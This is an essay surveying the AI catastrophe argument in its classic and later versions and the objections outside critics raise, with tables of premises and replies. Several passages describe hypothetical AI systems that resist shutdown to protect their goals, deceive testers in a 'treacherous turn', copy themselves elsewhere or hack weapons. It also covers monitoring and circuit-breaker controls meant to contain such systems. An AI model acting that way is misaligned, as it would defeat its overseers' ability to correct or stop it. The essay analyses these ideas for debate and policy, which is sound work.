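# Why outside critics of AI catastrophe arguments often miss the strongest objections

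## The catastrophe argument and the complaint about its critics

The catastrophe argument is a chain of premises leading to the conclusion that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked out much of it in essays from the 2000s onwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). The community that has since formed around the argument includes research institutes, charitable funders, safety teams inside AI companies and an online forum, LessWrong. Many people outside this community have published reasons for rejecting the argument. Since at least 2018, people inside it have complained that these critics seldom answer the argument point by point. They often add that outsiders miss its weakest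 steps and that insiders raise better objections.

### The classic argument

The version in Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book, the classic argument, has five premises:

1. People can build AI that is far more capable than they are.
2. One such system may leap far ahead of everything and everyone else.
3. Its goals will probably differ from ours.
4. It will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.
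5. People will fail to stop it.

A toy story shows how the premises fit together. Garfinkel (2018) retold it in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. A factory owner gives a superintelligent machine the goal of maximising paperclip production. The machine works out that the best plan is to turn all the world's resources into paperclips, and it is so capable that nobody can stop it.

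The case for premise 1 starts from the limits of the brain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) notes that a brain must fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a computer chip can run through two billion cycles in that time. These figures suggest that human ability is nowhere near a ceiling, though they don't show that machines will think well, or when. Garfinkel accepts this step but doubts several later ones.

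Premise 2 combines several ideas. A discontinuity is a jump in AI capability far larger than the earlier trend would predict. The atomic bomb was such a jump in explosives. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert on explosives, told President Truman the bomb would never go off. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Whether one occurs depends on the returns to self-improvement, meaning how much further progress each gain in capability yields when applied to AI research. Suppose an AI system makes its successor 10 percent better. If the successor can then manage a 12 percent improvement, and the next one 14, growth keeps accelerating. If each round yields half as much as the one before (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), the total gain levels off at about 21 percent.

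Carlsmith separates five things that discussions of AI "take-off" tend to conflate: progress may be fast, it may break with the historical trend, it may leave one actor far ahead of the rest, feedback from AI into AI research may drive it, and a particular system may keep improving itself. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, capability could grow very quickly while staying on trend, with many rivals at about the same level. The classic argument needs one actor to be far ahead, and the other four are reasons to expect that.

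Premise 3 draws on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Carlsmith's example is a program that plays suicide chess, where the aim is to lose. Making the program more intelligent would not change its goal to winning. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not justify the "probably" in premise 3. Carlsmith allows that intelligence and good goals might still go together in practice. The classic argument therefore adds that people cannot state precisely what they want. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, illustrate this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold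 and found that this included his food. Bostrom adds that a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than anything like human values.

Premise 4 depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The sand counter has a reason to stay on, even if it places no value on its own existence, because switching it off would stop the count. It also has a reason to protect its goal, since it would no longer count sand if somebody changed the goal to counting shells, and a reason to acquire more cameras and computers, which would make the count faster and more reliable. Bostrom claims only that these means help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The classic argument requires the stronger claim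 that a system would pursue them far enough to push humanity aside.

The simplest reason for premise 5 is that a system much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking would win a contest with them. Bostrom's book adds the "treacherous turn", in which a system that understands its position behaves well while it is weak and acts on its real goals once nobody can correct it. Good behaviour in tests would then prove little. Carlsmith contrasts children's lies, which adults see through, with the lies of someone much cleverer than the listener.

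### How later versions changed it

Most of the classic writing predates the field's shift to deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. Later authors rebuilt the argument, each dropping or replacing different parts.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, did not rely on the leap in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In his first scenario, companies and governments train AI on things they can measure, such as the number of crimes reported rather than the number prevented. They hand over more and more decisions to AI, and people gradually lose the ability to steer toward what they care about. In his second scenario, training happens to favour systems that seek influence. These systems behave well until some shock makes many of them fail at once.

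Carlsmith's version has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. First, it becomes feasible to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Second, there are strong incentives to build them. Third, it is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems seek power and do serious damage, on the order of a trillion dollars. Fifth, this power-seeking scales up until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. Sixth, that outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith doesn't assume any of the five kinds of take-off or a single dominant machine. He points out that chimpanzees have lost control of their fate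 even though no single human rules the world.

He also gave the first three premises probabilities of 65, 80 and 40 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. He put the whole argument at about 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent in May 2022. The first three multiply to about 21 percent, so his original estimate implies roughly a one in four chance that the last three all hold if the first three do. Other writers divide the same argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats situational awareness as a separate precondition, meaning that some systems know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. A treacherous turn would hardly be possible without that knowledge.

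Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow modern AI through training rather than design it piece by piece, so nobody chooses its goals, and it ends up with strange preferences only loosely related to what the trainers rewarded. Their argument depends on the difference between systems people can safely test and the first system able to overpower them. Methods that worked on the earlier systems have to work on that one at the first attempt, whether AI reaches that point through steady progress or a sudden jump.

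Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that even an obedient AI could lead to catastrophe. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could end humanity, such as an engineered virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Very capable AI would speed up the discovery of such recipes and put them within reach of groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made sarin gas in the 1990s.

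| Premise | Classic argument | Christiano | Carlsmith | Yudkowsky and Soares | Nielsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI is possible | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| One system leaps ahead | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Only a point past which people cannot correct AI | Not needed |
| Its goals differ from ours | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| It seeks power | Needed | Second scenario only | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
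| People fail to stop it | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed, but against dangerous technology |

An objection can therefore defeat one version of the argument but not another. Proof that AI capability will never jump would defeat the classic argument but weaken Carlsmith's much less. If AI never sought power, Carlsmith's argument would fail, but Nielsen's would be unaffected. Nielsen thinks many people have mistakenly dismissed the whole danger because they find rogue AI implausible.

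Critics can also complain that a believer who loses one version of the argument can move to the next. Garfinkel called this pattern "justification drift" and treated it as a possible sign of motivated reasoning. Carlsmith accepts that some arguments have shifted but says the basic claim has stayed much the same, that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, with the wrong objectives, might have reason to disempower people. It is also not obvious which version is current. Swoboda and colleagues, summarising the usual reasoning in 2025, still list runaway self-improvement as a step, four years after Carlsmith made the argument without it. A critic who attacks that step is therefore answering an argument people still make.

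### Insiders, outside critics and strong objections

An insider works in, takes money from or regularly takes part in the AI risk community, whatever they conclude about the risk. An outside critic criticises the catastrophe argument without belonging to that community. The difference is a matter of degree, and some of the best-known figures are hard to classify.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against a sudden leap in a long 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky on a blog where both wrote. Insiders have read him ever since, and his participation makes him almost one of them, though he starts from very different assumptions about growth and about which futures would be bad. The philosopher David Thorstad worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre with close ties to effective altruism, and went on to write a blog critical of the movement. He knows the literature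 from within but has left the community. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years. He understands the technology better than most insiders do and is plainly outside their community, yet Carlsmith names a 2019 piece by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador among the objections he set out to address. Expertise in AI is separate from expertise in the argument about AI, and few people have both.

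A strong objection challenges a premise that the current argument needs, survives the known replies, and could change an informed believer's estimate. For example, if an objection persuaded Carlsmith to halve the 40 percent he assigns to the difficulty of building safe systems, his total would also halve, with everything else fixed. Questions that can change estimates this much are cruxes, meaning that their answers would noticeably change what one or both sides believe. People who disagree can also agree in advance on questions that could separate their views and then study them together, which is called adversarial collaboration.

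The third test favours insiders' standards because passing it requires changing believers' estimates. Carlsmith concedes that the people he talks to most about these issues are "heavily selected for being concerned about them", and that the same is true of him. A critic who thinks nobody can put sensible probabilities on events decades away might be right and still fail the test because believers don't share that premise. The first test also favours insiders, though less obviously, because they write most of the revisions that determine which argument counts as current. The tests measure whether criticism engages the argument on its own terms, which is what the complaint is about, but not whether those terms are good.

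### The complaint

Insiders were looking for good counterarguments before anyone complained that they were missing. *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, a LessWrong post from January 2016 or earlier, announced a plan to build the strongest possible case against the AI risk thesis and asked readers for the most convincing arguments they had found. One commenter said there was surely no need to point to Hanson.

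In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel presented the shortage as a criticism, mainly of his own side. He said the published case for catastrophic accidents consisted of Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's essays and a handful of shorter pieces, and that there was "very little substantive written criticism" of it. Many people had expressed doubts or dismissed the idea, but hardly any sceptical experts had written out, point by point, where they thought the mistakes were. He did not take this as a sign that the argument was sound. Many AI researchers who encountered a summary of it found it implausible, and he thought the community should take that seriously. He also had his own objections to the supposed jumps in capability and to the way the toy scenarios treat goals.

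A few months later, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who has since worked on the idea of "gradual disempowerment", put the complaint most bluntly. He wrote on LessWrong, in *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* (Krueger, 2019): "We have no good critics." He meant that he knew of nobody both qualified to refute the argument and seriously invested in doing so. He named LeCun and Andrew Ng, another leading figure in machine learning, as examples of critics who thought the argument so obviously wrong that they saw no point in saying more.

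Commenters under the post were less bleak. One suggested Sarah Constantin as the best "serious critic", for an essay on performance trends in AI that had made the commenter think there might be less cause for worry, or more time. Someone replied that more time would not change the picture much. The first commenter added that the best criticism from insiders came from people who roughly accepted the arguments in *Superintelligence* and worked on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) but disagreed on many particulars, such as Christiano. The commenter thought a serious critic should be fluent in Bostrom's arguments, be serious about trying to solve the problem, and expect to have to answer replies. The first and last are fair to ask of anyone, but it is harder to ask for seriousness about solving the problem from someone who doesn't think it exists. Another participant,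 who sometimes wrote sceptical pieces, replied that it was frustratingly difficult to get any counter-criticism. The commenter admitted to having read little of that person's work, so at least some of the silence came from insiders.

Someone else in the thread asked when a lack of knowledgeable critics should count as evidence that a position is true. The answer was that it depends on how many people have had reason to examine the position. Everyone relies on two and two making four, so the fact that nobody disputes it is evidence that it is true. In 2019 very few people had examined the catastrophe argument closely, so the lack of good critics was weak evidence in its favour.

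The third early statement is *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective altruism. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) repeat the point about sceptical experts and infer from it that Garfinkel had probably examined the classic arguments as carefully as almost anyone in the world. Exceptions discussed in the interview include Hanson's *I Still Don't Get Foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion), Katja Grace's *How far can AI jump?* and Brian Tomasik's reply to Bostrom's arguments for a rapid take-off. All three concern premise 2. Grace and Tomasik were insiders, and Hanson was nearly one.

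These three statements provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. When the interview appeared, Garfinkel said he had recorded it about a year earlier, so all three date from roughly the same twelve months. Two come from one person, and the third is a response to him. Garfinkel also said in the interview that the newer arguments, which he found more plausible than the classic ones, came down largely to a couple of blog posts from the past year. This helps the critics' case, because an outsider who wanted to answer the best version of the catastrophe argument in 2019 would have had trouble finding it written out at length.

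That excuse has weakened since Carlsmith's report and the books and papers that followed, but people still make the complaint. Swoboda and colleagues wrote in 2025 that hardly any scholarly publications rigorously develop a position against existential risk from AI, with a few exceptions such as a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. One member of Swoboda's team works at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Their finding is about academic publishing. By then, outside critics were easy to find in newspaper interviews, opinion pieces, blogs and social media, and Swoboda and colleagues gathered the objections they examined from such sources.

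## Outside critics who say the danger is unlikely or controllable

Two surveys by people who reject AI risk scepticism list the objections that critics have raised. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts 35 objections into six groups. The largest group, with 13 entries, is technical and includes the claims that superintelligence (an intellect far better than people in almost every domain) is impossible, that AI can remain a mere tool, and that people can always turn it off. The other groups concern priorities (the danger is too distant, or other problems matter more), safety research (nobody can do it yet, or it can't succeed), ethics (smarter beings deserve to win), bias (most AI researchers aren't worried) and miscellaneous objections, including the hope that regulation will prevent trouble.

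Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, answers most of these objections in a few sentences. He compares the sceptics to people who deny climate change, and thinks an intelligent person could hardly study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) likewise sorts objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". The surveys are more useful for learning what objections people have raised than for judging whether any of them are right.

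Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's reply to Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, is an example. Shermer objects that doomsday scenarios need a long series of conditions to hold and fail if any one of them doesn't. They reply that AI already does harm, which is true but beside the point. Carlsmith took the need for many conditions seriously, which is why he put a probability on each of his premises. A better reply is that the catastrophe argument has several versions, so a failed condition in one doesn't refute the others.

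### Human-level AI is far off

Ng once compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, thought people were confusing real advances in one part of AI with "the enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a related argument in her 2021 paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*.

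The strongest version of the argument is that skill at a narrow task is poor evidence of how close general intelligence is. AI researchers have misjudged this before. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped to make significant progress with ten people in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI research to climbing a mountain where each apparent summit hides a higher one.

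This is an objection to the timing of premise 1 more than to the premise itself. A delay of a century would refute Carlsmith's version of the argument, which runs only to 2070, but not the classic version, which has no deadline.

The usual reply is that making AI safe could take even longer than making it capable. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reworked version of the Mars comparison, in which humanity is already planning to move there without having considered what people will breathe. Ng answers that the future is too uncertain for such concerns to be meaningful. Michael Littman, another computer scientist, said in a 2015 interview that designing safety mechanisms for general AI was a bit like trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars. That argument was reasonable in 2015 but is much weaker now that researchers have capable systems to study. Narayanan and Kapoor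 note that tests for deception are already a standard part of evaluating powerful models.

Progress has also disproved some claims about what AI can't do. Yampolskiy's list includes the objection that AI can't come up with anything new, which goes back to Ada Lovelace in the nineteenth century. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, describes how quickly this changed his mind. Early in the year he would have said that superintelligence was probably at least the better part of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. This is one person's forecast, and it relies partly on results in fields where answers are easy to check. But it has become hard to argue from what AI fails at today that superintelligence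 is centuries away.

A current version of the objection depends less on present failures. Newport (2026), a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that many key innovations are still missing. He doesn't think that enlarging today's language models will supply them. The obvious reply is that AI systems might find the missing ideas themselves. Newport calls this a warmed-over trope from the 1960s, but its age doesn't make it wrong. Thorstad and the AI researcher François Chollet have given more detailed reasons to expect self-improvement to stall.

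Ng and Mitchell kept their general view after ChatGPT appeared. Ng answered a 2023 public statement on extinction risk with a letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, in which he called for a conversation about realistic risks. Mitchell told El País in April 2024 that AI getting out of control and destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". Swoboda and colleagues observed in 2025 that LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, differ so wildly in their assessments that at least one leading expert must be fundamentally wrong. These statements all predate the results of 2026, so they can't show whether those results changed any of the three critics' views.

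### An intelligent system would not pursue a foolish goal

Many critics find the paperclip story self-contradictory. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that a machine smart enough to take over the world would not misread a simple instruction so badly. In his view, weighing one goal against another is part of intelligence. This is an objection to premise 3, that the system's goals will probably differ from ours, and it doesn't depend on when the system arrives.

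The standard reply distinguishes understanding a goal from sharing it. Bostrom's sand counter could know that its builders would have preferred something else and still keep counting, because counting is its goal. This reply works against Pinker's version. Mitchell, however, told El País that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values", which does contradict premise 3. But this is a statement of belief, and anyone who accepts the premise will want to know what would make the system care.

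Alexander Kruel, a blogger whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggested that research and development favours AI systems that understand what people mean and do it, because each generation has to beat other products at this and companies drop the systems that fail. This is a better objection than Pinker's because it is about which goals are likely, which the orthogonality thesis leaves open. Yampolskiy answers that "better" does not mean perfect, and that almost all existing software shows how poor the development process is. A more serious difficulty is that companies select for behaviour they can see. A system planning a treacherous turn would pass the same tests as one that shared its users' goals, so Kruel's mechanism works only if companies can tell the two apart.

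LeCun has disputed premise 4, that AI would seek power. In a Facebook post that Yampolskiy quotes, LeCun wrote that evolution gave people the desire to control resources and influence others because it helped them survive, and that engineers have no reason to build such drives into machines. He then addressed the reply from instrumental convergence, using the example of a robot that is told to fetch coffee and destroys everything in its way. He argued that engineers would have to be extremely talented to build that robot, yet too careless to put obvious safeguards into its objective.

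Yampolskiy objects that LeCun is dismissing research showing that such drives emerge for economic and game-theoretic reasons. That gives LeCun too little credit, since he stated the opposing argument and answered it. But his answer is weak because it assumes that engineers can write the safeguards into the objective. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone writes the objectives of modern AI.

### Refusing to build it, or switching it off

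In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker imagines a doomsday computer that is malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof, and concludes, "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, relied instead on people stopping a dangerous AI after it was built. He asked whether they wouldn't notice that it was about to wipe them out and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from malicious use.

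Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks into what they call the checkpoints for intervention argument. It attacks premise 5, that people will fail to stop the system, and runs as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after humanity had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include building the AI in the first place, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
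3. At every checkpoint people reach, they have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions at these points.

Of the five checkpoints, only the decision to build comes before superintelligence exists. Swoboda and colleagues find none of the other four convincing, because a superintelligence would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, find unknown flaws in military software and hack into weapons nobody had given it. It could also store copies of itself elsewhere before anyone tried to shut it down, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would do widespread damage. Yampolskiy points out that nobody can simply switch off computer viruses, which are far less capable.

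Swoboda and colleagues think the decision to build is a more promising checkpoint, but it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to stop everyone from building it. They doubt that people will do either. People may miss the danger because new abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and tools for inspecting the models can give plausible but misleading results. On cooperation, they point out that no leading company joined the six-month pause in training more powerful systems that a 2023 open letter asked for.

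The argument also has a simpler problem. Its conclusion is that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, which few believers deny. Premise 5 is a prediction that they won't, perhaps because the profits are too tempting or because each company fears the others. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Pinker's advice not to build the machine, and they wrote a book because they don't expect people to follow it unprompted.

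The reply about later checkpoints is not decisive either, because it applies only to a system that outclasses humanity in everything from the day it exists. If capability rises step by step, people will first deal with systems that are dangerous in some ways and clumsy in others, and an off switch may well work on those. An insider, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, made the fullest use of this point in a 2019 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy include in their survey. Shah thought there was about a 90 percent chance of things going well by default. He expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and he expected people to learn from the smaller failures. His example was the research on fairness that followed when people noticed that AI systems were treating groups unequally.

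This argument gives a reason, which Pinker and Schmidt left out, to think that people would recognise the danger in time. It would fail if the most dangerous systems hid their faults. It also does little to show that rival companies or countries would act together on a warning.

### AI depends on people for power and parts

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues (2023) discuss the later checkpoints in more detail in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. All four are AI researchers, and one is a vice president at Google. They grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, and ask how it could cause human extinction.

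Richards and colleagues begin by disputing the common idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. They argue that one species eliminates another by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and that current AI does none of these. It also can't sustain itself without people to supply its energy, chips and networks. A superintelligence would presumably see this and want to preserve humanity, which would be as necessary to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us. Killing everyone would make sense only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and everything that links them. Richards and colleagues expect that to take a long time,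 since robots improve more slowly than software, and they see each major step as a chance to intervene.

This objection counts against both premises 4 and 5, because it implies that seizing power would be self-defeating and that people would have time to prevent it. It is stronger than the off-switch argument. The abilities that Swoboda and colleagues list (trading, hacking, persuading) could bring an AI system money and access, but none of them alone would enable it to run a copper mine.

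Richards and colleagues raise the objection that a superintelligence could persuade or trick people into doing the physical work. They recommend teaching people about AI and building tools against manipulation, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails, and they say that predicting a superintelligence's tactics would not yield concrete measures. This is sensible advice against present-day fraud, but they leave open whether it would protect people from something much more persuasive than any swindler.

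The comparison with plants also has a weakness, because people depend on plants completely and still clear forests and breed crops to suit themselves. An AI system's dependence on people protects humanity from being killed off too early, but it doesn't keep people in charge. The catastrophe argument covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and a system that needed workers could take control and keep the workers. It could also wait until machines can maintain and replace themselves. Timing does matter here, since the protection ends at that point.

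Richards and colleagues do win one exchange. They accept that AI could cause extinction and argue only that this is too unlikely to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yampolskiy replies to people who think superintelligence almost impossible that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, counts against their view. Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. An infinite loss would outweigh everything else at any probability above zero, which would end all debate about priorities. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on infinite value, since a 5 or 10 percent chance of catastrophe would be alarming on any ordinary estimate of what would be lost.

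### AI as normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology," an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, is the most developed of these critiques. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They present this as a worldview and acknowledge that they haven't tried to answer counterarguments point by point.

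Their first argument is that AI's effects will spread slowly. A new AI method has no large effect until somebody turns it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations rearrange themselves around it. Each stage limits how fast the effects can spread. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had hardly raised measured productivity, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. If this pattern holds, people will have time to notice problems and respond, however fast research advances.

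The second part is about control. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route to disaster into two steps, in which greater capability gives AI systems more power and more power leads to loss of control. They say that people who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step and rely on alignment to give a very powerful system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power. They list methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives each program access only to what its task requires. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they add that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.

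Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paperclip story by arguing that a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and that its owners would shut it down long before they let it run anything important. The known reply is the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is too powerful to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor do answer this objection. They call deception an engineering problem and say testers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to catch it, and keep further defences outside it.

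The strength of this answer depends on how far the system outclasses its testers. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. They therefore predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They consider many existing persuasion tests too easy, because the AI only has to change someone's opinion or get them to give up a £20 bonus. If either prediction clearly failed, their argument that AI can be controlled would lose one of its supports. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeover, disputed these predictions at length. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, covers many of the same points with another year's evidence. Its author suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's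 essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

Two omissions by Narayanan and Kapoor matter more than their lack of point-by-point replies. They exclude military AI because they say it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis, yet armed forces have unusually strong reasons to hand over power to AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But AI companies now use their own systems to write code and do research, so development is a kind of deployment, and it faces fewer of the obstacles that slow adoption in hospitals and law firms.

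Narayanan has changed his position on this last point. In the September 2025 guide, he and Kapoor wrote that their reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. They also said that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. He took the possibility seriously but said he wasn't very worried about it.

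That September, commenting on figures from the AI company Anthropic, Narayanan wrote that people stay in control because AI-assisted work still has to pass through them at many points, and that fully closed self-improvement could end that control. He thought regulating such self-improvement would be better than limiting computing power. He still doubts that it would produce superintelligence, because the main bottlenecks lie outside the AI systems. He also does not expect a sudden break when AI can do nearly every separate task in a job. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Those companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Anthropic's figures still showed zero at the highest level of automation.

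The original essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. That is now out of date about who writes the code, though it may still be fair about the results. The broader claim that AI diffuses slowly mostly holds up after the progress of 2026, because it never depended on AI being weak. Narayanan was still arguing for it in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). But he now allows a large exception. Insiders who expect a catastrophe often expect it to begin with AI research that no longer needs people, and Narayanan agrees that people could lose control there.

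The premise numbers in the table are those of the classic argument.

| Critique | Premise attacked | Known reply | Do the critics answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is far off (Ng, Brooks, Mitchell, Newport) | 1, mainly its date | Safety work may take longer still, and AI may find the missing ideas itself | Partly. Ng says the future is too uncertain to plan for, and Newport dismisses self-improvement as an old trope |
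| An intelligent system would not pursue a foolish goal (Pinker, Mitchell) | 3 | A system can understand human goals without sharing them | No, though Kruel offers a mechanism |
| AI will not want power unless engineers build the drive in (LeCun) | 4 | Power is useful for almost any goal | Partly. He relies on safeguards written into the objective |
| People can refuse to build it or switch it off (Pinker, Schmidt in 2016) | 5 | Rivals will build it anyway, and a superintelligence would prevent shutdown | No, and Schmidt later changed his view |
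| AI depends on people for power and parts (Richards and colleagues) | 4 and 5 | It could manipulate people, or rule them without killing them | Briefly on manipulation, not on rule |
| AI will spread slowly and stay controllable (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 2, 4 and 5 | A system could deceive its testers, and self-improvement could outrun control | Yes on deception. Narayanan now treats full self-improvement as a possible exception |

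## Outside critics who object to the attention and power the argument attracts

Many critics object to how much attention the catastrophe argument gets and to who benefits, and say little about whether its premises are true. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* responded in June with an editorial. "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that talk of an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete over AI, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, told the journal that industry leaders' letters were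 "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, says she lost her job for raising concerns about language models. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public discussion with the philosopher Émile Torres, she described Kenyan workers who screened ChatGPT's output. One of them said that five months of this work had affected him so badly that he lost his family. In her view, companies talk about saving humanity while exploiting people like him. She also recalled that Hinton, asked on CNN about her concerns, had called them minuscule compared with his own.

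Worry about extinction can crowd out these concerns only if attention is limited. Richards and colleagues argue that it is, since governments can pass only so many laws each year and researchers can study only so many risks. In an interview that September, Richards said that a politician who heard a long list of AI dangers would remember extinction and forget that biased models shouldn't decide who gets a mortgage. Policies can also conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models makes sense to prevent a rogue system, but it may hinder efforts to make AI transparent or prevent monopolies. Richards and colleagues don't want research on extinction to stop, and Richards said he would have supported a statement that researchers need to consider the risk.

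Critics repeated the complaint in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down. Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) objected that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) treated the warnings as a way to tell investors that the companies' work is supremely important. Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026) reported Gebru's suspicion of regulatory capture, meaning that companies want rules that favour them.

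### The distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the reasoning from the *Nature* editorial, a blog post by Thorstad, remarks by Gebru and similar material:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation, companies frame the debate around future risks, and political leaders focus their proposals on AI that doesn't exist yet.
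2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

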